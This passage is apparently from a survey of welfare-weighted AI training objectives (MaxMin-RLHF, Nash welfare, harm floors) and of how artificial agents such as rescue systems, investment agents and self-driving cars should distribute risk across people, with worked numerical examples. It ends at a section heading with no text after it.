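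## Training objectives that give more weight to the worse-off (2018–2026)

A developer can choose how much weight to give the worse-off and build it into the training objective. Researchers have done this since 2018, first for classifiers and later for language models. Most of their objectives average a function of each person's welfare that flattens as welfare rises. Depending on how sharply it flattens, the resulting rule ranges from the plain average to maximin.

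### A cautious observer as a constraint

Many automated systems predict something about a person, such as a suitable salary, and the prediction determines what she gets. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) measures her benefit b by comparing the prediction with the outcome she deserves. In one version, b is 1 plus the prediction minus the deserved outcome, so an accurate prediction gives her a benefit of 1 and a higher one gives her more.

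They then ask how a model looks to an observer behind the veil, who has an equal chance of being anyone the model judges. She values a benefit of b at b^α, with α between 0 and 1, so her expected utility is

(b₁^α + … + bₙ^α) / n.

The developer minimises prediction error on the condition that this number is at least τ. A lower α makes the observer more cautious, and a higher τ makes the condition stricter.

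Their example has four salary models and five people. The last column sets α to ½.

| Model | Benefits | Total | Average of √b |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 for everyone | 4 | 0.894 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 4 | 0.884 |
| C | 1 for everyone | 5 | 1 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 5 | 0.996 |

Ranking the models by equality alone puts A above D, although D is better for four people by at least 0.1 and worse for the fifth by only 0.02. The cautious observer prefers D to A. When two models have the same total, she prefers the more equal one, so she ranks A above B and C above D.

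The condition is convex because b is linear in the prediction and b^α flattens as b grows, so standard algorithms can find the exact optimum. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell as they made the observer more cautious or raised τ. Raising τ also often limited inequality between individuals. It consistently narrowed the gaps between social groups in false positives and false negatives, even though the method doesn't use group membership.

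However, the condition applies to an average, so it doesn't protect any particular person. If four people got 1.25 and the fifth got 0, the average of √b would be 0.894, the same as for model A. The method also takes what people deserve from the data. If the data record an unfairly low salary as the deserved one, a model that repeats it appears to give that person the full benefit of 1.

### Statements that a group can accept

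Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used the same family of functions to choose text. Small groups of people in the UK, 3,211 participants in all, wrote opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A version of DeepMind's language model Chinchilla then wrote 16 statements meant to win the group's agreement. A reward model predicted how strongly each member would agree with each statement, given that member's own opinion, and the system scored each statement by

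W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)),

where u is predicted agreement. Here a higher α means more aversion to inequality. When α is 0, W is the average. As α approaches 1, W becomes the geometric mean, known as *Nash welfare*, and as α grows without limit, W becomes the lowest score in the group.

Suppose three people's predicted agreement is 7, 7 and 2 for one statement and 5, 5 and 5 for another. The first statement has a higher average, 5.3 to 5, but the second has higher Nash welfare, 5 to 4.6, and a higher minimum, 5 to 2.

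On 41% of the questions that divided the group, the system that ranked statements by the average produced one that every member at least somewhat agreed with. The same model without the ranking step did so on 32%. Participants preferred the system's best statement to their favourite opinion from another member 65% of the time.

The choice of welfare function made little difference. Bakker and colleagues had people rate statements chosen by the average, by Nash welfare and by the minimum, and no function scored best on its own measure. In the only difference that was clearly more than chance, the least satisfied members agreed more with the statements chosen by the average than with those chosen by the minimum, even though the minimum is meant to favor them.

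Their explanation is that ranking by the average already raises agreement among dissenters, so all three functions lead to similar results. The reward model's training could also have contributed. The model learned only from people's choices between two statements, and adding a constant to all of one person's scores would fit those choices equally well. Such a constant cancels out when the system ranks statements by their average, but it can change who appears to be the least satisfied, so these errors would affect rankings by the minimum most.

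The result also comes from small groups and candidate statements that one model wrote to win agreement. Perhaps few of these statements pleased most of a group at the expense of one member, as the first statement in the example does.

### Training for the group that does worst

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought maximin into preference training. They first prove that a single reward model fails groups with unusual preferences. For each group, they compare the policy that RLHF produces from everyone's comparisons with a policy trained for that group alone. The group's loss is at least

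constant × ε × (1 − η),

where η is the group's share of the comparisons and ε measures how far its preferences are from those of the others. With two groups, ε is the same for both. If they supply 80% and 20% of the comparisons, this minimum loss is four times as large for the minority.

The paper calls this an impossibility result, but no shared policy, including a maximin policy, can be ideal for two groups that want different things. The theorem shows that the minority has more to lose from pooling, which is a reason to keep the groups' rewards separate. It doesn't determine how to combine them afterwards.

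The proposed method combines them by choosing the policy with the highest value of

the lowest E[r(u)] over all groups u − penalty for leaving the starting model,

where E[r(u)] is the average reward of the policy's responses according to group u. Developers usually don't know who belongs to which group, so an algorithm has to find out. It starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the model that best predicts her comparisons, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats. At each step of policy training, the system finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the policy in that group's favour.

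In a small test with GPT-2, Chakraborty and colleagues simulated a majority of 80% who wanted positive film reviews and a minority of 20% who wanted short ones. Standard RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the maximin method produced positive, short reviews.

They then used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. When the two groups were equally large, a single reward model correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, the figures were 72% and 42%, so the model did worse than guessing for the minority. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's. It covers three datasets, each with two groups.

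| Dataset | MaxMin | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| P3 | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

The middle column is the fairest comparison, because the maximin method also learned from equally large groups. The method's advantage in that column is between 1 and 8 points, and each of the 50 test prompts counts for 2 points.

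Both groups did better under the maximin method, so these experiments don't show what maximin costs when helping one group hurts another. They also combine two changes, learning separate rewards and maximising the lowest. They don't include a system that learns the same two reward models but maximises their average, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from maximin.

### How much data each party must supply

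*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the developer knows which party, either one person or a group of stakeholders, made each comparison. In its example, half the population values responses A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Pooled comparisons split evenly between every pair, so the developer can't identify B as the compromise from a single reward model. Learning the two sets of rewards separately makes this possible. The average is ½ for all three responses, but Nash welfare and maximin both favour B.

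Learning a separate reward function for each party takes a lot of data. Zhong and colleagues reduce the amount needed by assuming that parties differ in only a few ways. Responses might have thousands of measurable features, for example, while people's tastes differ only in how much they value brevity, warmth and caution. The method estimates these shared dimensions from everyone's data, then each party's position on them. To allow for error, it judges every policy by the lowest welfare consistent with the data.

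They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most a multiple of

C × √[(r² + d r² log(d) / M + log(M/δ)) / n].

Here n is the number of comparisons from each party, M is the number of parties, d is the number of features, and r is the number of shared dimensions. C is small if the data cover the responses that the best policy would give. The term containing d is divided by M, so parties benefit from one another's data. Quadrupling n halves the bound.

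The same bound holds for average welfare, Nash welfare and maximin, so a developer can't cite it as a reason to prefer the average. The three may still differ in how hard they are to learn, because it is only an upper bound.

In a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, they compared this method with two that pooled the data, one giving every comparison equal weight and the other giving every party equal weight. Both pooled methods remained well short of the best policy however many comparisons they received, so giving parties equal weight doesn't make up for discarding the record of who said what.

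### Averaging before or after taking the minimum

Chakraborty and colleagues average over responses before taking the minimum over groups, so their objective is ex ante. An ex post objective would take the minimum over groups for each response and then average over responses. They cite the principle that society should maximise the minimum utility of all individuals, but this principle doesn't specify whether to average or take the minimum first.

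Suppose three responses are worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) to two groups, the same numbers as in Lottery and Safe, and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| Policy | Lowest expected reward (ex ante) | Expected lowest reward (ex post) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first response | 0 | 0 |
| First or second, with equal chances | 5 | 0 |
| Always the third response | 4 | 4 |

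No policy can score above 5 under the ex ante rule, because the two groups' rewards never add up to more than 10 and so their expected rewards can't both exceed 5. Training moves towards the even mixture because, whenever the policy favours the first response, the second group does worse and the next step shifts the policy towards the second response. To get the ex post rule instead, a developer could score each response by its lowest group reward and run ordinary training on those scores. The resulting policy would always choose the third response.

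Which rule is better depends partly on how often the system makes choices for the same people. If it makes 100 such choices for the same two groups, the worse-off group's total reward is about 460 on average under the mixture, compared with 400 under the third response, so even a planner who cares only about final totals could choose the mixture. If the system makes only one choice, such as one about medical treatment, the mixture leaves one group with nothing.

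The issue doesn't arise for the salary models or the consensus statements, because each person gets one definite result. It does arise for Zhong and colleagues, because they average each party's reward over prompts before applying the welfare function. This is true even though the reward-based part of their theory covers only policies that give one fixed response to each prompt. If two equally common prompts both offer A, B and C, a policy that answers A to one and C to the other gives each party ½ on average, as much as always answering with the compromise, B. If B were worth 0.4 to each party, all three welfare functions would score the policy that uses A and C higher than always answering B.

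Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, state explicitly that they measure welfare ex post. They study how many questions a chatbot should ask before it plans a trip or draws a picture. In their model, each user has n yes-or-no preferences. There are two types of user with opposite preferences, except that each preference has a probability p of being reversed. The chatbot asks about k preferences and guesses the rest, and the user's utility is

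U = n − k − wrong guesses.

Apart from a constant factor, welfare is the average of U^(1−γ), where a higher γ means more aversion to inequality.

They prove that the chatbot never needs to choose its response at random. The welfare of a random policy is an average over its possible responses, so at least one of those responses is as good as the policy. A chatbot averse to inequality hedges instead. Suppose there are ten preferences, the types are equally common, and p is 0. Without asking anything, the chatbot can suit one type perfectly, for utilities of 10 and 0, or hedge by satisfying half of each type's preferences, for utilities of 5 and 5. If γ is ½, the perfect match scores 1.58 and the hedge scores 2.24. A coin toss between the two perfect matches also scores 1.58, but under ex ante maximin it would score as high as the hedge.

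Asking a question can be even better, because one answer reveals the user's type and everybody then gets a utility of 9. Whether the chatbot asks can depend on γ. With six preferences and 90% of users in one type, guessing gives an average utility of 5.4, while asking gives everyone 5. A chatbot that maximises the average therefore guesses, and 10% of users get a utility of 0. With γ at ½, the chatbot asks, because the average square root of utility is 2.24 if it asks and 2.20 if it guesses.

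More aversion to inequality doesn't always lead to more questions. If p is above 0, some users want the opposite of every remaining guess and end up with a utility of 0 however many questions the chatbot asks. Questions then can't raise the minimum, and Park and colleagues find that the maximin chatbot asks none. The result also depends on how much each question lowers utility. In a test with 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, a question lowered utility only 0.3 times as much as a wrong guess. The best number of questions was four for average welfare, nine when γ was 5, and all ten when γ was 10. Asking all ten guarantees each person a utility of 7.

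### How the groups are drawn

Maximin over groups still adds up welfare within each group, so the boundaries can decide the result. Consider two responses and four people:

| Response | Ann | Bob | Cat | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Q | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Grouping Ann with Bob and Cat with Dan gives group averages of 4 and 4 under P and 5 and 1 under Q, so maximin picks P. Grouping Ann with Cat and Bob with Dan gives averages of 8 and 0 under P and 3 and 3 under Q, so maximin picks Q.

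The rule also depends on the number of groups, ranging from the plain average with one group to maximin over individuals with a separate group for every person. In Chakraborty and colleagues' algorithm, the developer must set this number in advance, and this seemingly technical choice partly determines how egalitarian the system will be.

The algorithm groups people who make similar choices, so a defender can argue that most responses should suit a group's members about equally well. This is a good argument if the groups are uniform, but people with similar tastes in answers can have very different amounts at stake, and comparisons reveal little about that. Treating groups equally also gives a group of ten people as much protection as a group of ten million. Zhong and colleagues give every party equal weight, call this a normative choice, and leave others to decide who the parties are.

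### How the rewards are scaled

Suppose response X is worth 1 to one group and 9 to another, and response Y is worth 4 to both. Maximin picks Y. If the developer adds 5 to all of the first group's scores, X becomes (6, 9) and Y becomes (9, 4), and maximin picks X, even though the first group's choices fit both sets of scores equally well. Nash welfare also picks Y at first, because 4 × 4 is more than 1 × 9, but it picks X if the developer adds 10 to both groups' scores, because 11 × 19 is more than 14 × 14.

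The rules are sensitive to different changes:

| Rule | Same constant added to all groups' scores | Constant added to one group's scores | One group's scores multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | No effect | No effect | Can change the choice |
| Nash welfare | Can change the choice | Can change the choice | No effect |
| Maximin | No effect | Can change the choice | Can change the choice |

Nash welfare requires positive rewards, so Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to keep them positive, and they acknowledge that a different constant could lead to a different policy. The average doesn't have this problem because it only compares gains and losses, but it still needs a common unit.

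A developer could set each group's zero point at the average score of the starting model's responses. Maximin would then help the group that had gained least from training. That might be a reasonable aim, but this group need not be badly off in any other sense. It could easily be one that the starting model already served well.

### Large gains for small losses

Maximin ranks salary model A above model D because the lowest benefit is 0.8 under A and 0.78 under D. Choosing A spares one person a loss of 0.02 but gives up gains of 0.1, 0.12, 0.3 and 0.5 for the other four. Harsanyi's objection to Rawls therefore applies to training objectives too. Rawls answered that such choices don't arise for a society's basic institutions, but that doesn't help a developer comparing two models.

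This objection is strong against maximin but weak against giving the worse-off more weight. Heidari and colleagues' functions extend to negative values of α, where a benefit of b scores −b^α and caution increases as α falls. Model D scores higher than A until α falls to about −64. Nearly every rule in the family therefore avoids maximin's choice, but the developer must pick a value for α.

### Maximising welfare with limits on harm

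A developer can also maximise average welfare and rule out policies that harm anyone too much. Wojtowicz and colleagues formulate this as

maximise w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ, with each Uᵢ at least bᵢ,

where w is a person's weight and b is the lowest welfare the developer will accept for that person. They measure welfare relative to a system that chooses at random between two options, so a floor of 0 means that nobody does worse than under random choice. The highest floor that everyone can meet at once gives maximin, with average welfare as the tie-breaker. Lower floors leave more room for the average.

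The floors work by changing people's weights. In the earlier example, 70% of people gain 1 from answer A and 30% gain 5 from answer B. Compared with random choice, always giving B leaves each person in the minority 2.5 better off and each person in the majority 0.5 worse off, for an average gain of 0.4. With a floor of 0, the system has to choose at random, which eliminates that gain. In effect, the floor raises the majority's total weight from 0.7 to 1.5, where the two answers tie. With a floor of −0.25, the system can give B 75% of the time, for an average gain of 0.2.

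In this example the floor protects the people with the least at stake. A limit on harm compares each person with a baseline, while maximin and prioritarianism compare people with one another, so the two approaches can help different people. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a softer limit, which they call public spirit. It lets a person lose out if society gains enough, and a parameter γ between 0 and 1 sets the exchange rate:

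(1 − γ) × personal loss ≤ γ × average gain.

The majority loses 0.5 and the average gain is 0.4, so the system may always give B if γ is at least 0.56.

The floors apply to a person's average welfare over all the questions the system answers, which makes them easier to meet. If a second, equally common question has an answer that everyone prefers by 1, the majority's gain there offsets its loss from B, and the system can always give B even with a floor of 0. But averaging also means the floors hold only ex ante. At the clinic, Lottery satisfies a floor of 4 for each patient because both expect 5, although one of them will get nothing. If the floor had to hold in every outcome, only Safe would satisfy it.

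Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the floors using preferences over chatbot responses from 2,387 people in the Community Alignment dataset. Both maximising average welfare and RLHF left some people worse off than random choice would have. The floors prevented this, but raising them lowered average welfare. Most of this loss came from a few people whose floors the system could only just meet. When the researchers removed one of these people from the data, everybody else gained. An individual floor can give someone with unusual preferences something close to a veto. A floor on a group's average is less demanding, but it can hide harm to individuals and again raises the question of how to define the groups.

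For all four of their datasets, the researchers report how much welfare is lost under a different protection, the strategyproof rule of following a randomly chosen person. Average welfare under this rule fell short of the highest possible by 15.7% for kidney allocation, 26.0% for chatbot responses, 31.0% for food donations and 41.8% for trolley problems. The loss was smallest in the kidney data, which had the largest majorities. People there mostly agreed on what should count in a patient's favour and differed over how much, so a randomly chosen person usually made a choice that suited the others.

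## How an artificial agent should spread risk over people (2022–2026)

An agent that drives a car, invests savings or sends out rescue teams makes risky decisions itself, whereas a chatbot that answers questions leaves them to its users. Designers of such agents must therefore decide how cautious to make them. They usually give an agent an objective function, which scores outcomes, and build the agent to maximise the expected score. Thoma points out in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) that this makes the agent neutral about risk in whatever the function measures.

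Many people are more cautious than an agent that maximises the expected number of lives saved. Suppose a rescue centre can send its only team to one accident, where it would certainly save one person, or to another, where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The agent would choose the second accident, because the expected number of lives saved is 1.5 rather than 1. It would still do so if the chance of saving three were only 34%. Thoma thinks that many human coordinators would save the one person, and that doing so is neither irrational nor immoral.

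### The moral proxy problem

Whether the agent should share this caution depends on whom it acts for, a question Thoma calls the *moral proxy problem*. It could act for the person who would otherwise have made the choice, such as a driver or the coordinator on duty, or for someone who controls many such choices at once, such as a designer or regulator.

A coordinator may face a choice like this once in her career, so an agent that acts for her should match her attitude to risk, as long as it is reasonable. If nobody knows her attitude, the designer could use the most cautious reasonable one, as Buchak recommends. But the designer's program will face the choice repeatedly. Over 100 independent pairs of accidents, the cautious policy saves 100 people, while the risky policy saves 150 on average and has about a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that a designer who still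 insisted on the cautious policy would be unreasonable.

Her other example is a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian who is stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A driver might stay in the lane to rule out two deaths. But over 100,000 independent cases, staying would kill about 300 people and changing lanes would kill about 200.

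Coordination gives cautious users no reason to accept a risk-neutral design here, because the outcomes and probabilities of each choice stay the same whatever the other agents do. It would if a common rule benefited every user, as when cars coordinate to prevent traffic jams. Designers who defer to users build systems that will almost certainly do worse in total, but overriding users gives companies and governments control over decisions on which reasonable people disagree, and users have to live with choices they would never have made. Thoma leaves the problem open, but she argues that current design practice tacitly favors the designer.

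In these two examples the danger falls on other people, whose interests support risk neutrality more directly than the totals do. Suppose someone is equally likely to be any of the four people in the rescue case. The risky policy gives her a 37.5% chance of survival, and the cautious policy gives her 25%. Her only possible outcomes are survival and death, so she prefers the risky policy however much she dislikes risk. This argument fails when the cautious option guarantees each person something worth having.

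### A thousand gambles

Suppose an agent chooses for 1,000 people. Each can have 4 units of welfare for certain, or a gamble with a half chance of 10 and a half chance of nothing. The certain option adds up to 4,000. If the gambles are independent, their total averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of

10 × √(1,000 × ½ × ½) ≈ 158.

The chance that the gambles produce less than 4,000 is below one in a billion. It is almost as certain that about 500 people will get nothing.

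If a single event decides every gamble instead, the total still averages 5,000, but there is a 50% chance that it is 10,000 and a 50% chance that everyone gets nothing.

The table shows how good this is under several rules. Each number is the level of welfare that would be just as good if everybody had it for certain.

| Rule | Certain option | Independent gambles | One shared gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
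| Expected welfare | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Ex ante, square root | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Ex post, square root | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Fleurbaey's function, square root | 4 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Worst-off person in each outcome, averaged | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Buchak's observer, r(p) = p² | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Caution about the total, r(p) = p² | 4 | 4.91 | 2.5 |

The last row describes a planner who cares only about the total but applies Buchak's risk function to it. When the gambles are independent, the total carries almost no risk, so this planner accepts them and rejects the shared gamble. A planner using Fleurbaey's function makes the opposite choices. This planner favours the shared gamble because everyone ends up equally well off, and ranks the independent gambles last because they will almost certainly leave half the people with nothing.

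So a designer can't tell whether correlated risks are worse without first choosing a welfare rule. The designer also has to count any further damage from a shared failure. If 1,000 patients fall ill on the same day, for example, hospitals may be unable to treat them, which would make the shared gamble worth less than the table shows.

Thoma's argument for risk neutrality therefore also assumes that the designer judges the results by their total. Someone who gives extra weight to the worse-off can look at all 1,000 gambles together and still prefer the certain option. If each person has the risk function r(p) = p², each also values the gamble at only 2.5 and would rather have 4 for certain. A designer who chose the gambles for their larger total would then be overriding everyone's preference.

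### Shared models and shared errors

Risks to different people become correlated when the results have a common cause, such as an error in the model or a fall in the market. Using the same program for everyone isn't enough to correlate them, since a thousand cars can follow one rule and still meet unrelated pedestrians. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) traces the concern to work by Kleinberg and Raghavan in 2021: if many institutions use the same model, its errors are perfectly correlated across them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that agents built on one model can all fail on the same input, and that their agreement makes the wrong answer look reliable.

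Uncertainty about the odds has a similar effect. Suppose the designer doesn't know whether the gamble succeeds 30% or 70% of the time and considers both equally likely. Each person still has a 50% chance of getting 10, but the total will be near either 3,000 or 7,000. The gambles now have a 50% chance of doing worse than the certain 4,000, however many people take part. Thoma avoids this problem by assuming that the agent knows the exact probabilities and that the cases are independent.

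Even a weak correlation matters in a large population. If the correlation between any two people's results is ρ, the standard deviation of the total for n people is

5 × √(n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

With 1,000 people, a correlation of 0.01 between the gambles' outcomes raises the standard deviation of their total from 158 to 524, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 1,588. The certain 4,000 is then only about 0.6 standard deviations below the gambles' expected total, so the gambles no longer beat it almost every time. Adding people doesn't solve this, because the standard deviation of the average outcome per person never falls below 5√ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

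*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents in financial markets, likewise predicts that correlated risk persists as the number of agents grows. It also finds that two highly capable models from different companies are more correlated with each other than two weaker models from the same company. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) recommends using models from several developers, so that one model's errors don't turn 21 seemingly different investment methods into "a single hidden bet". Using several developers may help less as models improve, though it is not yet clear whether the market finding holds in other fields.

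Correlation can also concentrate bad luck on one person. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the worry that one worker could be rejected for every job because all the employers use the same algorithm. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If they share one model that makes the same error every time, the chance is 20%. The average number of rejections is two in both cases, but the shared model makes the final distribution more unequal, whereas the shared gamble made it more equal.

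### Adjusting for risk before or after adding people up

Nebel's choice between ex ante and ex post methods also arises for a planner who simply adds up welfare. The ex ante method adjusts each person's prospects for risk before adding, and the ex post method adjusts the total. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, uses a case in which Afryea and Beom-seok both have the risk function r(p) = p². Either each gets 5 for certain, or a coin toss gives 11 to one and nothing to the other.

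The toss always produces a total of 11, so there is no risk in the total to adjust for, and the second method picks the toss by 11 to 10. Each person values a half chance of 11 at ¼ × 11 = 2.75, so the first method picks the certain option by 10 to 5.5. In the case of the thousand people, the first method values the independent gambles at 2,500 and the second at about 4,911, so only the second prefers them to the certain 4,000. Both methods value the shared gamble at 2,500, because each person's risk is then the same as the risk to the total.

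Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes to risk requires the first method. We should be cautious on someone's behalf because we should be able to justify a risk to that person, and neither Afryea nor Beom-seok would accept the toss. But a planner who values outcomes by their total can't agree, since the toss leads to a better outcome however it lands.

The conflict doesn't depend on adding up welfare. As with the fair coin and the trick coin, an impartial planner can consider two gambles equally good in every state even though everyone affected prefers the same one. Mogensen uses the Allais choices to build such a case for Afryea and Beom-seok, with two gambles that differ only in who gets which prize. A planner who sides with them has to care about something besides how good the outcomes are. Consequentialists can't accept this, because they judge choices only by their outcomes.

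The philosopher Richard Pettigrew had proposed the second method, in which a single risk function for the whole group gives extra weight to its more cautious members. He argued that total utilitarians who adopt it might have to prefer human extinction to the risk of a terrible future. He also accepted that the method can override what everybody wants. Mogensen objects that a planner who overrides people can't defend the method as respect for their attitudes, though he doesn't claim that overriding them is always wrong.

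The first method is limited because Mogensen holds that a person who exists in only some possible outcomes has no expected welfare. One repair is to calculate people's prospects separately for each possible population, then adjust for the uncertainty about which population will exist. But in his example, adding one person with a life worth living to a single outcome, with nothing else changed, lowers a prospect's score from 6.67 to 4.56. Mogensen knows of no rule that both respects individuals' attitudes when the population is fixed and gives acceptable results when it varies. His position therefore suits an agent that invests for existing clients much better than one whose decisions affect who will be born.

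### Proxy agents and off-the-shelf tools

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a Rethink Priorities report funded by an OpenAI grant, describes two ways to design an agent's attitude to risk. A *proxy agent* represents its user and copies the user's attitude. An assistant that sends emails in someone's name is a natural example. The developer of an *off-the-shelf tool* sets or limits the tool's attitude to get good results, and users choose among tools by comparing their track records. Intermediate designs include a proxy with limits on recklessness and a default attitude that users can partly adjust.

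The choice between tools and proxies depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser secretly bets a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. If the client was cautious only to make sure she had enough money, she has lost nothing, and this view of risk suits tools. A view that suits proxies is that she also cares about the risks she runs, as in theories that give chances a value of their own, so the bet harmed her even though it paid off.

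Clatterbuck and colleagues model a tool on a menu of investment funds. In figures from the broker Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested in 1970 would have grown by 2014 to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio, with a maximum loss of 14%, or $892,000 in an aggressive one, with a maximum loss of 44%. The menu lets each client choose a level of risk, but the clients' risks aren't independent, because everyone with the aggressive portfolio takes the 44% loss at the same time.

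Repeating a gamble can change whether a cautious user should want it. Many people would refuse a single coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750, but a hundred such tosses have an expected gain of $12,500 and only about a 7% chance of an overall loss. Thoma's argument about totals is much stronger within one person's life than across different people, because the person who bears the losses also receives the gains.

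Buchak's cautious default seems appealing when a developer doesn't know a user's attitude to risk. In her example, a driver whose seat belts are broken needs his passengers' permission to drive them, but doesn't need it to repair the belts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that an overcautious financial agent also harms its client, by depriving her of likely gains. Treating those lost gains as less serious than losses is itself a form of risk aversion. The reply works well for money, where gains and losses are the same kind of thing, but less well for cars, where the user gains time and someone else may be seriously injured.

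A proxy also has to find out its user's attitude to risk. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, people's choices between hypothetical lotteries predict their real behaviour poorly, and different ways of asking give inconsistent answers. People's general descriptions of themselves are more reliable but less precise, so the researchers suggest first sorting users into broad types.

More recent work suggests that developers can change an agent's attitude to risk, but only roughly. In *AlphaAgents* (2025), an investment agent recommended selling a company's shares when its prompt described a risk-averse client and buying them when the client was risk-neutral. A prompt for a risk-seeking client gave nearly the same results as the risk-neutral one. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports a larger effect. Training on a written description of a cautious character raised one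 model's score for risk aversion from 0.53 to 0.95. Such training can also change other dispositions, as the model's score for myopia rose from 0.33 to 0.70.

Without such changes, agents may all be similarly cautious. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) finds that models' risk attitudes cluster narrowly around the human average, while people's range from extreme caution to great boldness. An average attitude poorly represents users at either end, and it is also less cautious than Buchak's default.

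### A vehicle that distributes risk

A self-driving car that copies a driver's caution still needs a rule for how much risk it may impose on a cyclist. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that compares the risks to everyone on the road. It generates many possible paths and estimates, for each path and each road user, the probability of a collision and the harm it would cause. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends on speed, mass, the angle and area of impact, and whether a vehicle protects the person. The planner ignores age and gender. A person's risk on a path is the highest value that probability times harm reaches along it.

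The planner first sets aside paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, if it has an alternative. For example, it stays behind a cyclist when overtaking would be too dangerous. It then adds a risk cost to the costs of delay and discomfort and picks the cheapest path. The risk cost is

w_B × average risk + w_E × average difference in risk between two people + w_M × (greatest possible harm)^γ − w_B × responsibility discount.

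The w's are weights, and γ is at least 1. The discount reduces the weight of a risk to people who helped create it, for instance by breaking traffic rules, but never to zero.

Suppose one path gives the car's passenger a risk of 0 and a cyclist a risk of 0.04, and another gives both a risk of 0.03. The average risk is 0.02 on the first path and 0.03 on the second, while the difference between the two people is 0.04 on the first and 0 on the second. Adding the average and the difference with equal weights gives 0.06 for the first path and 0.03 for the second. The lower sum favours the second path, where the risk is shared equally, even though the total risk is 50% higher.

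Equal weights can also lead to a choice that helps nobody. If the first path instead gives the passenger a risk of 0.01 and the cyclist 0.03, its total is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04, while the second path's is still 0.03. Minimising the total then means choosing the second path, which raises the passenger's risk from 0.01 to 0.03 without making the cyclist safer. This violates ex ante Pareto. To rule it out for any number of road users, the equality weight must be at most half the weight on average risk.

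The harm term, which comes from Rawls's maximin, ignores probability, so a terrible but very unlikely collision counts as much as an equally terrible likely one. Harsanyi criticized maximin for the same reason. A larger γ shrinks the term, turning a harm of 0.5 into 0.125 when γ is 3, but it does so regardless of how likely the collision is.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignores risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the equal-weights and selfish planners both produced lower risks than the standard one. The equal-weights planner left its own car with about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed others to much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. These two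 groups still faced more risk than people in cars, because collisions hurt them more.

Few accidents occurred in the simulations, and they showed less of a difference between the ethical and selfish planners. Pedestrians and cyclists suffered similar total harm under both. The simulated road users didn't react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility discount. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) announced that it would next test the software in street traffic with a research vehicle called EDGAR.

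In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) used average risk, equality and greatest harm to train a driving agent by reinforcement learning. The agent maximises its driving reward while keeping the risk cost below a limit. They tested it on 75 recorded traffic scenarios not used in training. The table compares its average risks under the strictest limit with those of an agent trained without any risk cost.

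| Agent | Risk to its own car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| No risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |

The ethical agent was safer for everyone, including its own passengers, and even the selfish agent protected other people by driving more smoothly. But the results varied widely between scenarios, and under the loosest limit the selfish agent had the lower risk to its own car, 0.025 against 0.031. Neither research team tested a planner that minimises average risk alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the terms for equality and greatest harm.

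## What people choose behind the veil, and how language models divide goods (2023–2026)

The researchers who built these objectives chose the weights themselves. Experimenters can instead ask other people to choose, including from behind a veil of ignorance. Harsanyi expected people behind the veil to add up welfare, while Rawls expected them to protect the worst-off.

### Choosing a rule for an AI assistant

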